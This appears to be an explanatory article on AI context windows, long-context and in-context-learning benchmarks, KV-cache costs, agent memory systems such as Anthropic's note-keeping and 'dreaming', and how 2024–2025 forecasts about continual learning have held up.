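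However, a model gets no credit for a *CL-bench* task unless it meets every requirement, and tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would pass an average task about 17% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation suggests that a model can score badly and still have understood most of what it read. Whether that is good enough depends on the job, since a single missed step can ruin a legal filing or a drone flight.

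In one task, a user wants to send hazardous material by drone in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual requires. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the provided material and 62% misapplied something, with many doing both. Models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data, with an average score of 11.8%.

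Attempts to help the models have brought modest gains. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8% when it also received skills drawn from the material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods and found that they did little better than putting everything in the prompt. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to something in the task or the material, usually an explicit statement, so the models had the information but did not use all of it.

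GPT-5.1 and the other models in these tests are no longer the leading ones, and newer models may do considerably better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark of how agents learn from experience, lists two trials for each model. Every model scored higher on the second trial, with Claude Opus 5 improving from 42.2% to 47.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 27.8% to 33.2%. The second trials also took longer and cost more (for Opus 5, $721 compared with $411), so some of the improvement may have come from extra effort.

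## How long windows have become, and whether agents learn a job with them

Most of the tests described so far fit easily into a context window, but several months of work would not. Windows have hardly grown since Douglas spoke. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model in late 2026, accepts a million tokens, as many as Google offered its first testers in February 2024. But agents can finish much longer tasks than they could then, partly because they now keep notes and search old records outside the window.

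### A plateau at a million tokens

The figures below come from Epoch AI, Willison, Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) and, for Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Date | Model | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (limited preview) | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
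| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (beta) | 1 million |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |

Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10- to 50-fold. Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that window lengths had stayed about the same for two years. Both can be right, because nearly all the growth came before the summer of 2024. Since then, only one model in the table, Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout, has exceeded the longest window from that time, and Google's largest window has shrunk back to one million tokens.

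Epoch's method also gives a steeper trend than the record for the single longest window. Epoch fitted a line to models whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out, and the earliest models in its data qualified almost automatically. Llama 2 qualified with a 4,000-token window a week after Claude 2 came out with 100,000. From Claude 2 to Fable 5.2, the window grew tenfold in a little over three years, or roughly doubled each year. Thirty-fold growth a year from Google's first million-token window would have produced windows of more than ten billion tokens by now.

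At the end of 2025, Kai Williams of Understanding AI gave an 80% chance that the leading models' context windows would stay near a million tokens through 2026. He reasoned that larger windows cost more and that smaller ones work as well for most tasks. His forecast was correct for Claude, at least.

Reading a full window once costs about as much as it did in 2024. That year, Google charged $7 per million tokens for prompts longer than 128,000 tokens, twice its rate for shorter ones. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. Surcharges for long prompts have become less common. Willison noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its surcharge, while OpenAI still charged extra above 272,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and Google above 200,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

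The price of rereading the same material has changed more. An agent takes in its whole context at every step, so rereading makes up most of its usage. In Artificial Analysis's standard tests, Fable 5.2 took in 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 100 read for each one written. At full price, the reading would have cost about $226,000 and the writing $11,000. Developers therefore store the results of earlier reading and charge less to reuse them. Google's first such discount, in May 2024, halved the price but added an hourly storage fee. The discount on Fable 5.2 is 98%, which would cut the cost of reading to about $4,500 if all of it qualified.

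### How much room a job needs

Epoch AI worked out how much of a job a context window can hold. An agent that records a screen twice a second, at 250 tokens an image, uses 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens last about 33 minutes and ten million last five and a half hours. Epoch estimates that ten billion would last eight months, but this assumes recording day and night. At eight hours a day, they would cover almost 700 working days.

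Text is far more compact. Epoch assumed that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or about 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounded the total up to 100,000 tokens a day and multiplied by 360 days to get about 35 million a year. With 250 working days, a year comes to 25 million tokens, and the six months that Patel's video editor had spent in the job come to 12.5 million. This would fill about a dozen of today's windows, fewer than the 20 that Amodei's reading speed implied.

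An employee forgets most of those 12.5 million tokens, so a good selection might fit into one window. But somebody or something has to make the selection, and a text record would leave out much of what an editor learns by watching and listening.

### The cost of attention

In each layer, attention uses two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which the model uses to judge how relevant that token is to a later one, and a value, which holds the information the later token takes from it. The KV cache stores these so that the model doesn't have to compute them again each time it writes something. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which has 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number. The extra factor of 2 is for storing both a key and a value:

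$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

This is about 330 kilobytes a token, or 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. Real models can need memory on this scale. According to Willison, the smaller of two Qwen models that Alibaba released in January 2025 needs at least 120 gigabytes to process a million tokens. Its 7 billion weights take up only about 14 gigabytes, at 2 bytes each.

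Trenton Bricken told Patel in 2024 that people used to rule out long windows because attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. Douglas thought this concern was overstated. He said that the rest of the network also does a lot of computation on each token, and that this outweighs attention until the context is "pretty long". He added that when a model is writing, only the newest token has to be compared with earlier ones, so the computation for each new token grows only linearly with the length of the context.

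His first point holds for the windows most people had in early 2024. In a standard design of width d, each layer does about 24d² arithmetic operations per token on everything except the comparisons, and about 4nd on attention to n earlier tokens. The two are equal when

$$4nd = 24d^2, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 6d$$

With a width of 8,192, this happens at about 49,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes 20 times as much computation as everything else for the last token, and about 10 times as much on average over the whole prompt. So the quadratic term dominates at the length Douglas was praising, unless the developer has changed the design. Patel asked whether Google had done so, but Douglas did not say.

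His second point is also right, but resource use that grows linearly can still be large. The example model has to read its entire 330-gigabyte cache to write each token. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation generally needs its own cache, so a few very long conversations can fill the memory that would otherwise serve many short ones. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind decided not to release its 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost.

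### Finding one fact and using the whole input

The needle-in-a-haystack test that Google reported in 2024 requires a single match between a question and a sentence. But if someone asks which of a company's 300 contracts conflict with a new policy, the model has to examine all 300, and the answer is wrong if it misses one.

Epoch AI combined two tests that are harder than the needle test. In one, the model answers questions about the plot of a long story, and in the other, it retrieves a passage from a conversation that also contains a similar one. Epoch then estimated how long the input could be before a model's accuracy fell to 80%. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 877,000 tokens, close to its full window, and OpenAI's o3 reached 126,000 of its 200,000. Accuracy fell to 80% at about 2,400 tokens for GPT-4.1, which has a million-token window, and at fewer than 500 for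 Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window.

The best lengths on this measure had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, so models were getting much better at using long inputs while windows stayed the same size. But the measure is generous, partly because the story test stops at 192,000 tokens and the top score is therefore partly extrapolated. When the conversation contained seven similar passages instead of one, the same Gemini model stayed above 80% only with inputs of 8,000 tokens.

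Models also have trouble noticing what is missing. Willison described AbsenceBench, a June 2025 test in which a model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify the missing parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 96% on lists of numbers, 73% on poems and 40% on changes to code. The researchers suspect that attention can find a passage that is present but has nothing to match when one is absent. This matters for onboarding because reviewing a colleague's code partly means noticing what they forgot.

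People who used long windows every day reported trouble at much shorter lengths than Epoch's best score. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, said that every model seemed to get confused beyond 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Five months later, a user of Gemini 2.5 said "context rot" began at around 100,000 tokens.

These results are all for models at least a year and a half old, and current ones probably do better. But Anthropic still advises against relying on one crowded context. In the talk *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Anthropic engineer Martin (2026) recommends that a model not grade its work in the context where it did the work, because its judgments there can be unreliable. The model grades better in a second context that contains only the result and the standard.

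### What agents carry from one session to the next

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how Claude keeps what it has learned from earlier work. 杨's Chinese report on it, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), explains that the system does not change the model's weights and that Anthropic distinguishes it from both in-context learning and compaction. Claude keeps a log of each session, writes notes on what seems important, and loads a short selection of these notes when the next session starts. Between sessions, it can also reread the logs, correct the notes and organise them into a wiki, a process Anthropic calls dreaming.

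Newer models keep better notes. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the video game Pokémon Red, it wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, recording battles, items and characters more or less indiscriminately, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and tested rules and won four badges. Newer models are probably better at the game in other ways too, so better notes probably explain only part of the difference.

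In the same game, Claude wrote down a location incorrectly and fell through a trapdoor in all five runs that relied on the note. After dreaming corrected the note against the logs, Claude avoided the trap. Martin called this an anecdote, though he said other tests also showed improvements. An agent with a log can check its notes against the original record, which Patel's saxophone students could not do because they had only their teacher's notes.

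Anthropic also tested dreaming on 350,000 company documents containing about 420 million tokens, enough to fill 420 windows. As the number of dreaming sessions rose from 2 to 128, the score on questions about the documents went from 13% to 48%. Search alone scored 53%, and search with the wiki scored 61%. That comparison used only 25 questions, according to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), so the 8-point gain from adding the wiki is weak evidence. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki gave no clear benefit.

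Agents may not need the wiki at all. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a blog post from the software company Hatchery, reports that agents that simply search their own logs beat specialised memory systems, and that dreaming adds nothing when the model is strong. If so, most of the benefit comes from looking things up when needed, much as it did in the experiments with examples in the prompt.

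Keeping the logs partly addresses Patel's complaint that compaction loses the reasons for decisions. In the system Martin described, compaction shortens the working context but leaves the full log in place, so the model can fetch a detail that the summary left out. To do this, it still has to detect that something may be missing and search the right part of the log.

An agent can store the right note and still fail to retrieve it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark called Continual-ARC. The framework chose six notes before it saw each task, and the right rule was among them on only 40 of 154 occasions. Old notes can also do harm. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only ever added to its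 memory then scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Businesses can already buy memory of this kind. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes it as files that several agents can share and that developers can inspect and restore to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, one customer, Every, keeps its editorial principles and each user's writing voice in memory, and its writing tool returns only drafts that fit both. This is fairly close to what Patel wanted from his own tools, although it works only for preferences someone can put into words. A Claude agent gets new weights when its owner moves to a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

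### How the forecasts have fared

METR, an AI evaluation group, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In the figures Martin showed, this rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Task length grew 180-fold, while Claude's window grew only fivefold, from 200,000 tokens to a million. Models have become better at using their context, but the size of the window can't explain much of the improvement. Douglas's view in 2024 that context length was not what held agents back looks right.

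METR's measure requires success only half the time, so a 12-hour result does not mean the model can reliably do a day's work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* advertises Fable 5 as able to work for days at a time. Martin said long unattended runs also depend on the system around the model, which has to remember how the user likes to work (including when to ask for help), resist malicious instructions, and recover from failures. A longer window would help with only some of these tasks.

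Douglas's guess that fine-tuning might to some degree disappear has partly come true for customers. A business that might have considered training a model in 2024 can now use files to adapt Claude to its work. This doesn't show that fewer businesses fine-tune, and those with far more examples than fit in a context window still have a reason to. Among AI developers, the prediction has failed. Epoch AI credits reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, with significantly improving how well models use their contexts, so long context has depended on further training.

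Douglas also predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, agents do carry lessons from one session to the next, as he had expected in May 2025. But 杨 reports that in Anthropic's system, Claude is still poor at predicting what will be useful later, its notes still contain errors and outdated facts, and dreaming takes too much computing power to keep checking all of them. Calling continual learning solved would therefore overstate the progress. Amodei forecast an AI as good as a video editor with six months' experience between early 2027 and early 2029, so it is too soon to judge his prediction.
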